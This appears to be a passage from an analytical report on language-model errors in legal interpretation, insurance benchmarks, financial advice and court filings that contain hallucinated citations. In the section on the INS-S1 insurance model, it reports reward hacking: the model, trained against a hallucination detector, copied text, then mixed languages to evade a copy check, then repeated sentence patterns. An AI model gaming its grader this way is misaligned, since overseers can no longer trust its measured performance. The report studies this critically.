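In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, the model gave both verdicts across the nine wordings. This count overstates how erratic the models were, because one differing verdict out of nine is enough to be counted. GPT-4, the most consistent model, gave the same verdict to all nine wordings in only 5 scenarios, but in another 63 only one verdict differed. Across all 138 scenarios, about 18% of its verdicts went against its own majority. Some wordings would confuse people too, such as asking whether the reader disagrees that John is not covered. But even without the four most disruptive wordings, the verdicts were unanimous in only a third of cases.

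A model that always gives the same reply can also look unstable. If it always answers "yes" and always picks option A, that reply means "covered" under five of the nine wordings and "not covered" under the other four, the most even split possible. The smallest instruction-trained model, a version of Llama 3 with a billion parameters, had this split in 129 of the 138 scenarios. On the plain yes-or-no wording, it found the loss covered in all 138. Purushothama and colleagues compare such models to a stopped clock. Repeating a single wording would have made this model look perfectly reliable.

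Grimmelmann and colleagues found the same pattern in a dispute over a prenuptial agreement. The wife had filed for divorce, withdrawn the filing and filed again years later, and millions of dollars depended on which filing date ended the marriage under the contract. GPT-3.5 gave option A a probability of 91% when it was the first filing, and 91% again when the options were reversed. Claude 3 Sonnet gave option A 96% and 94%, so the two models agreed because both favored option A, whichever filing it referred to.

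Translation is another kind of rewording, and *Beyond Hallucination* proposes scoring consistency across languages separately from factual accuracy.

### Earlier words in the same conversation

In the *Snell* case, the federal judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and then whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping. ChatGPT answered yes. Grimmelmann and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same two questions, and it said installing the trampoline was not landscaping.

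They traced part of the difference to incidental wording in the model's first answer. The ratio of yes to no on the trampoline rose by 71% if the answer's list of examples ended with "or other elements" instead of "or other features", and fell by 30% if the answer included the phrase "ordinary meaning". Both versions of the first answer were acceptable definitions, so a handler who checked it would have found nothing to correct. In the HalluHard conversations, by contrast, an early error carried over into later answers.

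The style of the questions also affected the answers. Over 1,000 runs, the judge's wording produced a yes 12.4% of the time and a no 7.8% of the time, and the remaining answers were noncommittal. Casual wording of both the landscaping question ("whats landscaping mean?") and the trampoline question produced a yes 6.6% of the time and a no 42.4% of the time. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so current models may be less sensitive. The design is still useful because a tester can hold the final question fixed, vary the harmless text before it, and compare the results with those from a fresh conversation.

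### Rewriting the rule instead of the question

Some disagreement comes from the text the model has to interpret. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025), five open models judged whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from principles that Anthropic wrote for Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The researchers then told all the models to use the same interpretive method, such as reading the rule narrowly by its wording or broadly by its purpose. This usually reduced disagreement on the five most disputed rules, though some methods helped only with some rules.

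Rewriting the rules had a larger effect. The researchers gave one model 12 different interpretive instructions to stand in for 12 reasonable readers, then had another model revise the rules that divided those readers most. The rule "minimize overall threats to humanity" became "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", and average entropy fell from 0.413 to 0.033. One dissenting reader out of 12 in every conversation would give an average of about 0.41, while one dissenter in about 8% of conversations would give 0.033.

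Rewording a rule may increase agreement by changing what the rule requires. Another rule told the model to "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty, and the revision told it not to "promote or condone" them. Most of the human annotators saw no substantial change in meaning, but a reply with a soup recipe clearly satisfies the second version and arguably fails the first. An insurer that defined "storm" by a minimum wind speed would also get more consistent answers, but some customers would lose cover. The insurer could make that change in next year's policy but not after a loss.

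The readers in this test were also the same model given different instructions, so the result doesn't show that people, or even other models, would agree on the new wording.

### The case for models as aids to interpretation

Defenders of models compare them with what courts already do. In the Katrina litigation, the trial court found "flood" ambiguous, but the appeals court disagreed after consulting four dictionaries, an encyclopedia and two treatises. Critics accused the appeals court of choosing its materials to suit insurers. Arbel and Hoffman argue that using a model is cheaper, that others can rerun the analysis, and that the method is "good enough for many cases", especially where the parties can't afford long litigation. They advise checking results across several models and wordings.

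Grimmelmann and colleagues reran the Katrina analysis in a few hours for about $50, and they could find its weaknesses only because Arbel and Hoffman had published their code. A judge's private choice among dictionaries is much harder to audit. But a rerun can't show which of four conflicting results is right, and two models may agree because both prefer option A. Grimmelmann and colleagues argue that a method must give consistent results and match an accepted outside standard of meaning. They cite a comparison of GPT-3.5 with a survey of 2,800 English speakers, in which three of the four ways of questioning the model gave results significantly different from the survey's.

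Some take a middle position. Judge Newsom later ran each question ten times on three models and described the models as one aid to use alongside dictionaries. *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* (Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) warns against relying on chatbots to settle questions of meaning but gives guidance on using them with other tools. Using them this way seems most defensible, provided that the user reports every wording and run, not only the one that helped.

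People also disagree about interpretation. More than 1,300 US-based English speakers had judged the insurance scenarios that Purushothama and colleagues used, with about 30 people per scenario, and they often disagreed. GPT-4's probabilities predicted the human majority in 83% of scenarios, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". The 83% overstates GPT-4's accuracy, because the researchers used the human answers to choose the cut-off between the two verdicts. In one scenario, a sculptor fills a bathtub with paint and the tub cracks. The policy covers a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered", but only 17% of people chose that answer.

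Disagreement among people also differs from instability in one model. Grimmelmann and colleagues quote the scholars Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert, who liken a model's varying answers to one person answering the same question repeatedly, not to a poll of many people. A 14–6 split in a model's runs doesn't mean that 70% of readers would find the loss covered. None of these studies show how often a judge or claims handler would change their answer if asked 20 times, so they can't establish that models are less consistent than individual professionals. Courts can settle a disputed reading for later cases through appeals and precedent, but a model that starts each conversation afresh has neither unless its operator supplies them.

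### When the model changes behind the same name

A drift test measures the model as it was on the day of the test. In the prenuptial example, the model that Arbel and Hoffman used favored the second filing date by more than 100 to 1. OpenAI then withdrew that model. When Grimmelmann and colleagues put the same question to OpenAI's recommended replacement, it favored the first date by more than 2 to 1.

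A provider can also change what customers receive without changing the model's name. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, November 2026) uses "version drift" for changes to how a provider runs the same model, such as new safety filters or default settings, and "product drift" for the replacement or withdrawal of the model itself. As an example of product drift, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash in October 2026. Evaluations of 3.7 Flash then no longer described what customers who requested it received.

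Facchini tested for bias rather than legal interpretation, asking models how much to invest in a startup whose founders differed only in name and university. GPT-4.1 received identical prompts under the same dated model name in September 2025 and September 2026, with 5,400 calls each time. The average extra investment for founders from elite universities fell from €16,950 to €12,966, or from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. A repeat five weeks later gave 0.38, so ordinary variation between runs probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

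The evidence for a change is moderate. Taken together, the nine effects that Facchini measured differed between the years by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005), but no single effect passed the stricter test. The outputs also can't show whether OpenAI changed how it ran the model or replaced it.

Replacing a model can shift a bias from one measure to another. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. Its 2026 successor funded elite founders 33 points more often but gave those it funded only about €9,000 more. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have concluded that the bias had shrunk.

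Providers decide when such changes happen. The notice periods in their documents ranged from none to six months, and no contract that Facchini examined guaranteed a stable model. In the two cases where promised and actual notice could be compared, the provider had promised six months and given three.

Facchini recommends recording the model version with every answer and repeating an audit whenever the model changes. The version name alone isn't enough, because Claude Fable 5.1 returned the same name in September and October 2026 while its gap in favour of elite founders rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations. With only one repeat per model, some of that rise could be variation between runs. An insurer could rerun a fixed set of policy questions every week to catch such changes, although some customers might already have received different answers by then. Running an open model on its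 own computers would let the insurer decide when the model changes.

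## Tests built for insurance and finance

Insurers have few public sets of policy questions for testing models, because real contracts, applications and claims files are confidential. Researchers who build tests for the industry therefore often invent the contract, the insurer or the customer.

### A benchmark for reinsurance

*Prudential Reliability of Large Language Models in Reinsurance* introduces the Reinsurance AI Reliability and Assurance Benchmark (RAIRAB). Its author, Stella Dong of Reinsurance Analytics, wanted to find out whether a language model with the right controls could meet the standards that supervisors already apply to the models insurers use to calculate their capital.

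The benchmark has about 200 items:

- 120 excerpts from treaties, which are reinsurance contracts covering a whole group of policies
- 45 summaries of submissions, the information an insurer sends when it wants to buy reinsurance
- 20 loss bordereaux, which are lists of claims
- 15 statements of what the insurer has at risk, and where

About half of the items are fully synthetic, and Dong reconstructed the rest from public regulatory templates, so none is a real contract. Language models wrote the clauses and loss descriptions, which may make them tidier than those in a treaty that brokers have amended over many years. The tasks include interpreting treaty clauses, spotting changes in endorsements, checking claims and drafting documents for supervisors.

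Dong tested models from six families: DeepSeek V2, Llama 3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Mistral model, Claude 3 and 3.5, and GPT-4 and GPT-5. Several were already old when the paper appeared in November 2025. Each model did each task three times at a low temperature, in three set-ups. Zero-shot prompts contained only an instruction, and few-shot prompts added three to five worked examples. In the third set-up, the system retrieved passages for the model to cite by clause, software logged each step, and a person reviewed the output.

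The set-ups are compared on five measures. Grounding accuracy is the share of responses that the authorised documents support. The hallucination rate is how often the output contains unsupported clauses or values. Interpretive drift is the variation between the embeddings of the three answers. The transparency index scores citations, visible reasoning and logs. Compliance alignment is a checklist of approvals, separation of duties and documentation.

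| Measure | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Retrieval, logging and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding accuracy | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Hallucination rate | 21.4% | 15.2% | 12.8% |
| Interpretive drift | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Transparency index | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| Compliance alignment | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.82 |

Software checked whether the documents supported each output. Underwriters, actuaries and compliance specialists confirmed some of its verdicts by reviewing about 10% of the outputs without knowing which model had written them. The reviewers agreed well with one another (a kappa of 0.87), but the paper gives no sensitivity or specificity for the software. They could probably tell which answers came from the third set-up, since those cited clauses.

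### How much the controls improved the answers

Dong concludes that the controls cut hallucination by about 40%. This figure compares them with zero-shot prompting, which few insurers would use for serious work. Few-shot prompting, which takes little extra effort, had already lowered the rate from 21.4% to 15.2%, and the controls cut the few-shot rate by only 16%. They cut drift by 43% compared with zero-shot prompting and by 24% compared with few-shot. Grounding, transparency and compliance alignment improved more from few-shot prompting to the controls than from zero-shot to few-shot.

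Even the 16% reduction is less certain than it looks. The 95% confidence intervals for the two hallucination rates overlap slightly (13.9% to 16.5% for few-shot prompting, 11.5% to 14.1% with the controls), though the difference was statistically significant in four of the six task families. Intervals this narrow would require about 2,500 or more independent answers, but the benchmark has only about 200 items, and 18 answers about the same treaty excerpt, three from each of six models, are not independent. With 200 independent answers, the margin around 15.2% would be about 5 percentage points instead of 1.3.

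The study also can't show which control helped, because it added retrieval, logging and human review together. Logging doesn't affect the answers, but retrieval does, and review does too if reviewers correct mistakes. The paper is unclear about whether they did. If they only approved or rejected answers, 12.8% is the error rate of the model with retrieval. If they corrected answers, 12.8% is the error rate after an expert's check, which would be much more worrying for a reinsurer. Testing retrieval alone on the same items would have separated its effect from that of review.

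The paper nonetheless reports gains from individual techniques. It reports that retrieval with logging cut hallucination by 35–45%, and that training on reinsurance text cut errors on reinstatement clauses, which restore cover after a loss, from 25% to 20%. It also reports that small add-on modules reduced drift by about 18%. None of the three set-ups tests any of these techniques on its own, and the main results include no separate figures for them.

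Two of the measures partly score the controls being tested. Adding logs and human approvals to a set-up will raise its scores on an index that includes logging and a checklist that includes approvals, whatever the model writes. This weakens Dong's conclusion that "governance outweighs scale", which she bases on open models scoring about as well as proprietary ones on compliance alignment once they had the same controls. A record of who approved an answer has little to do with which model wrote it, and Dong publishes no hallucination rates for individual models.

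With the controls, 91% of responses had support in the documents, yet the hallucination rate was 12.8%. These figures add up to more than 100%, so they can't both be shares of the same responses. The hallucination rate may instead count individual clauses or values, in which case it can't be compared with the per-answer rates in other studies.

Dong also tested a conventional program that extracts data with fixed rules. Its row in the results has only four values for five measures. The value that seems to be its drift score is 0.19, higher than the 0.16 for language models with controls. A program with fixed rules gives the same output every time, so its drift should be zero. Either the number belongs to another measure, or the drift score measures something besides instability. The drift score is also based on embedding distance, so it could miss a change from 72 hours to 168.

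The financial benefits are weaker still. In what Dong calls an illustrative scenario, raising grounding and transparency from 0.8 to 0.9 lets a mid-sized reinsurer reduce its capital charges by 10 to 20 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), which frees several million euros. She also fits a regression to 60 test cases, linking both scores to the number of days a supervisor takes to validate a model. By its coefficients, moving from few-shot prompting to the full controls would save

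4.6 × (0.86 − 0.58) + 3.8 × (0.91 − 0.74) = 1.9 days

out of about 23. The validation time is itself a "proxy measure", and the paper doesn't explain how synthetic treaties came to have one.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this because the full set of test items isn't public. Researchers and supervisors can request the task templates, scoring scripts and some examples under a confidentiality agreement. Dong acknowledges that access is restricted and that the evaluators may be biased, and proposes a public version. Until someone builds one, the benchmark is more useful as a list of reinsurance tasks worth testing than as evidence of how far controls reduce errors.

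### An assistant for underwriters

Underwriters decide whether to insure an applicant and on what terms. In *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments*, Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on their benchmark, UNDERWRITE, in which the models assist underwriters at a fictional company, All National Insurance. The researchers work for Snorkel AI, an AI data company.

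Each of its 300 tasks is a conversation in which a simulated underwriter, played by GPT-4.1, asks for help with an application. The underwriter gives at most two facts about the applicant per reply, so the assistant has to ask for the rest. The assistant can read the company's guidelines and search a database of nine tables. Some of its tools overlap on purpose, to match real company systems.

In one kind of task, the assistant must determine whether an applicant counts as a small business. It can look up the applicant's industry code in the 2022 classification, but the official size standard uses the 2012 version. So it must convert the code using two other tables, find out whether the standard for that industry depends on staff size or revenue, and ask the underwriter for that figure.

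Qualified underwriters helped design the overall system. They judged only 55% of the first tasks realistic, partly because a task that suited one applicant made no sense for another. After the researchers revised their method, that figure rose to 88%. The benchmark uses only tasks the underwriters accepted.

| Model | Correct answers | Tool errors per conversation | Questions the user couldn't answer, per conversation |
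|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.3% | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5 | 83.3% | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Grok 4 | 83.3% | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.3% | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.7% | 0.66 | 1.61 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 71.7% | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 47.0% | 0.26 | 1.53 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 30.0% | 0.21 | 0.29 |

A tool error is a call to the database or another tool that fails with an error message. Such errors occurred in 32% of all conversations, and in 20–40% of those with the three most accurate models. They are a poor guide to answer quality, since GPT OSS 120B made very few tool errors but was right only 30% of the time. The better models tended to respond to a failed call by reading the table's description and trying again. Recovery from errors correlated with correct answers in every task type for which the researchers could calculate the correlation, with values from 0.41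 to 0.84. Counting tool errors also misses the more dangerous kind of mistake, a query that runs without an error message but looks up the wrong year's industry code.

The three most accurate models rarely hallucinated. GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano often did when the underwriter asked what other insurance to offer an applicant. In 58–66% of those conversations, they recommended products that All National doesn't sell. These products were all common elsewhere in the industry, so the models were probably drawing on general knowledge from training. The mistake also led them to ask the underwriter for details irrelevant to the application.

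These rates, both low and high, cover only one kind of hallucination. Dsouza and colleagues first tried general detectors, which found most hallucinations but raised too many false alarms, often by flagging faulty reasoning. They then built a narrower detector that lists the products in an answer and flags any outside the company's six lines of business. It was right on more than 95% of 50 hand-labelled samples. But an assistant could invent a deductible, a policy limit or an underwriting rule, and the detector would not flag it. The result for the best models therefore shows only that they rarely named a product the insurer doesn't offer.

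The benchmark's evidence on company-specific rules is more useful. The researchers had GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate how surprising each correct answer would be to a model without access to the company's documents. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right almost every time on the least surprising tasks but only 66% of the time on the most surprising. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell only from 92% to 88%. A general test of insurance knowledge would not reveal Haiku's weakness, because its errors come from relying on general knowledge.

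GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were also inconsistent. Their scores fell by roughly 20% when they had to be right on all four attempts instead of one. If Claude had a 90% chance of success on every task, it would get all four attempts right about 66% of the time, a slightly larger fall. Many of its failures are therefore probably intermittent, so an insurer could catch some of them by running important tasks twice and comparing the answers.

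### A model trained for insurance

General models struggle with insurance rules, which is one reason to train a specialised model. *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes INS-S1, a family of insurance models trained at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. The models come in two sizes, and the smaller builds on the open model Qwen3-32B. The researchers also wrote INSEva, a test of 39,166 questions ranging from professional exams to claims decisions and customer conversations.

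The larger INS-S1 model scored 90.1 on INSEva, compared with 84.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 82.5 for DeepSeek-R1. Ant Group wrote both the test and the training material, so part of the lead may come from training on similar questions. INS-S1 also led Gemini on CUFEInse, an academic insurance benchmark, by 90.0 to 85.1. This result is better evidence, though the researchers had also used CUFEInse to choose between training methods.

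Gains on claims-desk work were much smaller than the gain in the overall score. In a separate comparison of the smaller INS-S1 with Qwen3-32B, training improved the results as follows.

| Part of INSEva | Qwen3-32B | INS-S1, smaller model | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 81.2 | 89.8 | 8.6 |
| Chinese actuary exam | 75.3 | 85.5 | 10.3 |
| Claims reasoning | 71.5 | 77.5 | 6.0 |
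| Underwriting reasoning | 66.7 | 69.1 | 2.4 |

The model scored nearly 90 overall but got almost a third of the underwriting questions wrong, which an insurer might not expect from the overall score alone.

Zhu and colleagues also report a "record-low" hallucination rate of 0.6%, down from 2.8% for Qwen3-32B. The figure comes from HHEM, Vectara's program for finding unsupported statements in summaries. The researchers cite the 2024 version of the test. Gemini 2.0 Flash had already reached a similar rate, 0.7%, on Vectara's old, easier articles.

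A more serious problem is that the researchers used HHEM scores as a reward in training. The model first learned to copy the source text word for word, since a copy contains nothing unsupported. When the researchers penalised copying, it began mixing Chinese and English, which got past the check for copied phrases. They penalised that too, and it began repeating sentence patterns, so they added another penalty. The researchers deserve credit for describing all this. But because HHEM was used for both the training reward and the final grading, the model may also have learned to make errors that HHEM doesn't detect. A different detector, or people, should have done the final grading.

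In a double-blind comparison reported in the paper, Ant Group tested the larger INS-S1 and a general Qwen3 model of the same size on real customer queries, after training both on the company's business data. INS-S1 had a factuality rate of 92.5% and Qwen3 had 89.6%. About 7.5% of INS-S1's output therefore failed the factuality check, over 12 times the headline hallucination rate. The headline rate concerns summaries of a supplied article, while the 7.5% concerns answers to customers, so the 7.5% is the better starting point for an insurer planning a customer service. The 2.9-point advantage over Qwen3 is harder to judge, because the paper doesn't state how many queries it used.

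### Company filings and consumer finance

Documents are easier to find in finance, because listed companies publish their accounts. In 2023 Patronus AI, a company that evaluates language models, used US company filings to build FinanceBench. Fortune (2023) reported that Llama 2, with a retrieval system, answered 19% of the questions correctly and 70% wrongly, and gave no answer to the other 11%, so nearly four in five of the answers it gave were wrong. Llama 2 is long obsolete and the result is mainly of historical interest, but reporting wrong answers separately from missing ones is still good practice.

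A question about last year's revenue usually has one right answer, but a question about whether to pay off a debt or save into a pension needs several facts, a calculation and perhaps a warning. For *Artificial Authority* (2026), Saturn, a British company that sells AI software to financial advisers, put 121 questions of this second kind to 18 models and found that they made mistakes 57% of the time.

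Each model answered every question five times, producing more than 10,000 answers. The headline figure covers the 17 models still in use (Randall, 2026, *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*). These models passed 54% of the easiest questions and 12% of the hardest, which combined several tax rules with precise figures. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid models 49%. The best model, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning, failed 39% of the time, and the worst, Claude Haiku 4.5, failed 82%.

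An answer passed only if it included every figure, rule, warning and deadline that Saturn required. Like Harvey's all-or-nothing legal benchmark, this standard fails many fairly good answers. If each question had six requirements and a model had an independent 87% chance of meeting each one, it would pass only 43% of the time.

Most of the failures for which Randall gives a category were omissions. The last column of the table below shows each share multiplied by the 57% failure rate, assuming Saturn put each failure in only one category.

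| Type of failure | Share of failures | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete in some other way | 37.1% | about 21% |
| Missing a required figure, limit or deadline | 18.4% | about 10% |
| Invented rule | 6.1% | about 3.5% |
| Outdated rule | 2.3% | about 1.3% |
| Other failures | 36.1% | about 21% |

Invented rules are hallucinations by almost any definition, and outdated rules are too if the standard is whether a statement is true today. Together they account for about 5% of all answers. The last row probably mixes false statements with other faults, since Saturn also found miscalculations, missing risk warnings and answers that ignored coming tax changes. If every failure in that row were a false statement, the hallucination rate would be about 25%, and it could be higher if some incomplete answers also contained false statements. The 57% therefore measures inadequate answers,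 and a headline that calls them all "wrong" overstates how often the chatbots stated falsehoods.

Inadequate answers can do more damage than false ones. Actuarial Post's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* reports, among the worst cases, that Claude invented a rule allowing graduates to stop repaying a student loan if they moved abroad. This hallucination could have left them with higher repayments. Other answers advised people in debt to pay off whatever carried the highest interest first. The arithmetic is sound, but people who do this before paying their rent and council tax could face eviction or a visit from bailiffs. A scale that ranks errors by harm would put this advice near the top, although it may contain no false statement.

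The consumer group Which? found a milder error about insurance. According to TechRound, ChatGPT told the group's testers that travel insurance is mandatory for visits to countries in Europe's Schengen area. That is untrue for UK residents who don't need a visa. Someone who believed it might buy a policy they weren't required to have, but that would cost far less than going without one they need.

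Saturn has a commercial interest in the result because its customers compete with free chatbots for people seeking advice. Its chief executive also wants the UK's Financial Conduct Authority to regulate AI advice. The choice of questions and required points therefore matters, although a commercial interest doesn't make the findings wrong. The 43% pass rate would be easier to interpret if readers knew how often qualified advisers would pass the same test, answering in writing and without asking the customer anything. In similar tests, lawyers and doctors may have lost marks because their answers were short.

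How the more than 10,000 answers are graded also matters. *Money talks* (Ahmed, Almond and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot of models for simplifying financial language, in which researchers at the Financial Conduct Authority evaluated the output both automatically and with people, then compared the results. A similar comparison on a sample of Saturn's answers would show how much of the failure rate depends on the grader.

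The ranking of individual models is also less precise than a reader might expect from 10,000 answers. The study used only 121 questions, and repeating a question gives little information about how a model would handle a new one. Each model's failure rate therefore has a margin of error of up to 9 percentage points. Grok 4.5 failed 59% of the time and ChatGPT 5.6 Luna 58%, according to Actuarial Post, and that difference is too small to show which model fails less often.

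The repeats are more useful for measuring consistency, which an average pass rate doesn't show. A model that passes half the time might pass half the questions on every attempt, or every question on half its attempts. In the first case, a firm could learn which questions to send to an adviser, but in the second it would have to check every answer.

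## Errors recorded in professional use

A test can measure how often a model makes mistakes, but not whether the professional using it would notice them. Courts, clients and insurers have records of some mistakes that nobody caught in time. Courts have the largest collection, because judges publish their decisions and can look up the cases that lawyers cite.

### Charlotin's database of court cases

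Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started his database in April 2025 after noticing how little data existed on hallucinations in law. By late November 2026 it contained 2,334 cases from dozens of countries, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin finds cases through referrals and targeted searches, and uses software to extract and tag the details. His coverage is strongest for the United States, where court information is easier to obtain.

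Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a case if a court or tribunal found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, and discussed the use of AI more than in passing. An accusation by the other side isn't enough. Charlotin makes an exception for some decisions in which nobody confirmed the alleged use of AI, and calls this "a judgment call". He doesn't try to count every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

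Each entry records who used AI, which tool, the kinds of error and the outcome. The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which two New York lawyers used ChatGPT for research in a personal injury claim against an airline. Charlotin's entry lists ten instances of fabricated case law, seven of misrepresented case law and one of false quotation. When the court questioned the cases, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the lawyers and their firm.

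Few entries identify the source of the error this clearly. Vaquill, a company that sells access to legal data, analysed the database file in October 2026 and found 587 US entries involving lawyers. Only 117 named a tool. About 57 of those mentioned ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 mentioned a product sold to lawyers.

Sometimes it is unclear whether AI was used at all. In *State v. Smith*, decided in December 2026, a Nebraska lawyer admitted that two citations in her brief didn't exist but denied using generative AI to write that section. The state's Supreme Court never established where the citations came from. A tracker run by Axis Intelligence still listed the case as an AI incident, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026).

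The total also varies by source. In early June 2026, Charlotin had counted 1,058 US cases. The legal research services Lexis and Westlaw, which attach warnings to decisions that discuss suspect citations, had marked 889 and 797 respectively (UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026)).

### The Princeton study and a fake citation from 2009

People made up citations before they used language models to write. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, a study from Princeton University, mention one that a federal court in Puerto Rico discussed in December 2009, 13 years before ChatGPT's release. They say such fabrications were rare at the time, which is plausible. But they don't give a rate, so nobody can calculate how many of today's fake citations would have appeared without language models.

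The Princeton researchers identified more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations. They combined their own research with other public collections, including Charlotin's, so their total doesn't independently confirm his.

They also ran an experiment that counted a citation as hallucinated if no such case existed, or if the volume and page number belonged to a case with a different name. They checked each citation in Westlaw and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. This rule can't distinguish a model's invention from a person's mistake. For real filings, that distinction depends on what the court found or the filer admitted.

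Legal briefs contained errors that could be mistaken for AI hallucinations before ChatGPT existed. To build a test for citation checkers, Liu and colleagues collected 245 federal appeal briefs from 2012 to 2021. While trying out a checker based on GPT-5, they found 17 mistakes in the original briefs. One lawyer had cited volume 216 for a case in volume 276, which would count as a hallucination under the experiment's rule. They also found three references that they could neither locate nor confidently call nonexistent. A judge who saw one of these in a 2026 brief might well suspect that the lawyer had used AI.

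Many of the human mistakes were a single wrong digit or a misspelled name, and correcting the mistake leads to a real case that fits the argument. A wholly invented case has no such match, so looking for one could help investigators tell the two kinds of error apart, although models can also miscopy a digit.

In one experiment, researchers gave eight versions of ChatGPT 92 drafting requests modelled on real filings that contained fake citations. GPT-3.5 hallucinated about 25% of its citations. The rate fell to 1.2% with GPT-4o in mid-2024 but rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer versions also cited more cases per document and chose less famous ones, which take longer to check.

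### Who files them

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson report in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a summary of the Princeton work, that both lawyers and people representing themselves are submitting more fake citations. They also say the share from self-represented people has risen every year, but don't give the yearly figures. In Vaquill's count, self-represented people accounted for 885 of the 1,492 US entries, or 59%.

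Part of that rise may reflect more people going to court without a lawyer. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found that the share of federal civil cases brought by self-represented plaintiffs rose from 11.3% before generative AI to 16.9% afterwards. Self-represented people are still heavily overrepresented in the database, though the comparison is rough because the database also covers state courts and defendants. People without a lawyer often lack access to a commercial legal database, and many don't know that a model can invent a case.

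Vaquill's count of US entries involving lawyers also rose quickly, from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October.

### What a rising or falling count means

Fortune (2026) reported in May that new cases had risen from two or three a month to around five a day. Charlotin's later figures show a slowdown. The daily averages below are calculated from the counts Robert reports.

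| Period in 2026 | Cases | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 462 | 5.1 |
| April to June | 435 | 4.8 |
| July to September | 376 | 4.1 |
| October to 23 November | 117 | 2.2 |

Charlotin attributes the sharp drop in cases since October mainly to better models and tools. He may be right, but the latest figures are incomplete because he keeps finding older decisions. His database had 1,455 cases on 17 May. The November version has about 1,630 cases decided before that date, assuming the April-to-June cases were spread evenly over the quarter, so he added roughly 175 of them later. The drop will probably shrink as he adds more.

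Other writers describe the problem as still growing. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper on how models handle missing legal authority, cites a running total of 2,203 cases as of October, 1,264 of them from 2026. The Princeton researchers also plot a running total. A running total rises even when new cases are becoming less frequent, so it can't show whether the problem is getting worse.

Nor can the number of new cases, because it depends on four quantities:

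recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share with a fake citation × share of those caught × share of those reported

Suppose there are 100,000 AI-assisted filings in one year, 2% contain a fake citation, and courts or opponents catch half of those. If judges mention half of the caught filings in written decisions, the database gains 500 cases. The next year, the number of AI-assisted filings doubles, the share with a fake citation falls to 1%, and courts or opponents catch three-quarters of those. If judges again mention half of the caught filings, the database gains 750 cases, even though each filing is half as likely to contain a fake citation.

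Wider use of AI could also explain the whole increase in US cases involving lawyers, even if lawyers who use AI are no more careless than before. A survey cited by Snape (2026), in *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*, found that 69% of legal professionals used generative AI at work in 2026, up from 31% a year earlier. At the pace up to October, US cases involving lawyers would reach about 465 in 2026, up from 207 in 2025. Both figures are a little over double those of the previous year. The match may be a coincidence, since the survey counts users and not the documents they file.

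Nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork nightmare* covers a study that found AI-generated text in one in five complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. This is only partial evidence, because complaints usually cite fewer cases than later briefs, and AI-detection software makes mistakes.

Detection is also uneven. Courts have criticised lawyers for missing fake citations in their opponents' filings, and in at least two cases judges refused those lawyers fees or relief, according to an *ABA Journal* article quoted by Currier (2026). More checking would raise the number of recorded errors even if the filings stayed the same.

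Science has better data because researchers can check the references in whole collections of papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations in 2025 were hallucinated. It found a sharp rise after language models came into wide use, and the earlier papers provide the baseline for human error that the court records lack. A similar audit of a random sample of court filings from before and after 2022 would provide much of the information missing from Charlotin's database.

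### Deloitte's refund to the Australian government

In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report by the consulting firm Deloitte on a computer system that automatically penalises welfare recipients. The contract was worth A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, a welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a professor there with a book that didn't exist. The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that he found up to 20 errors, including references to nonexistent research and an invented quotation from a court judgment.

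Deloitte confirmed some references were wrong and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The corrected report disclosed the use of a language model, and the department said the substance and recommendations hadn't changed.

The case shows that invented sources can go unnoticed by both a large firm and its client. It became known because the report was public and a specialist happened to recognise a name. Most consulting reports are private, so similar errors in them would rarely reach the news. The refund is also a poor measure of the harm, since outsiders can't tell whether the recommendations stayed the same because they were sound or because nobody reconsidered them.

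### Claims against lawyers

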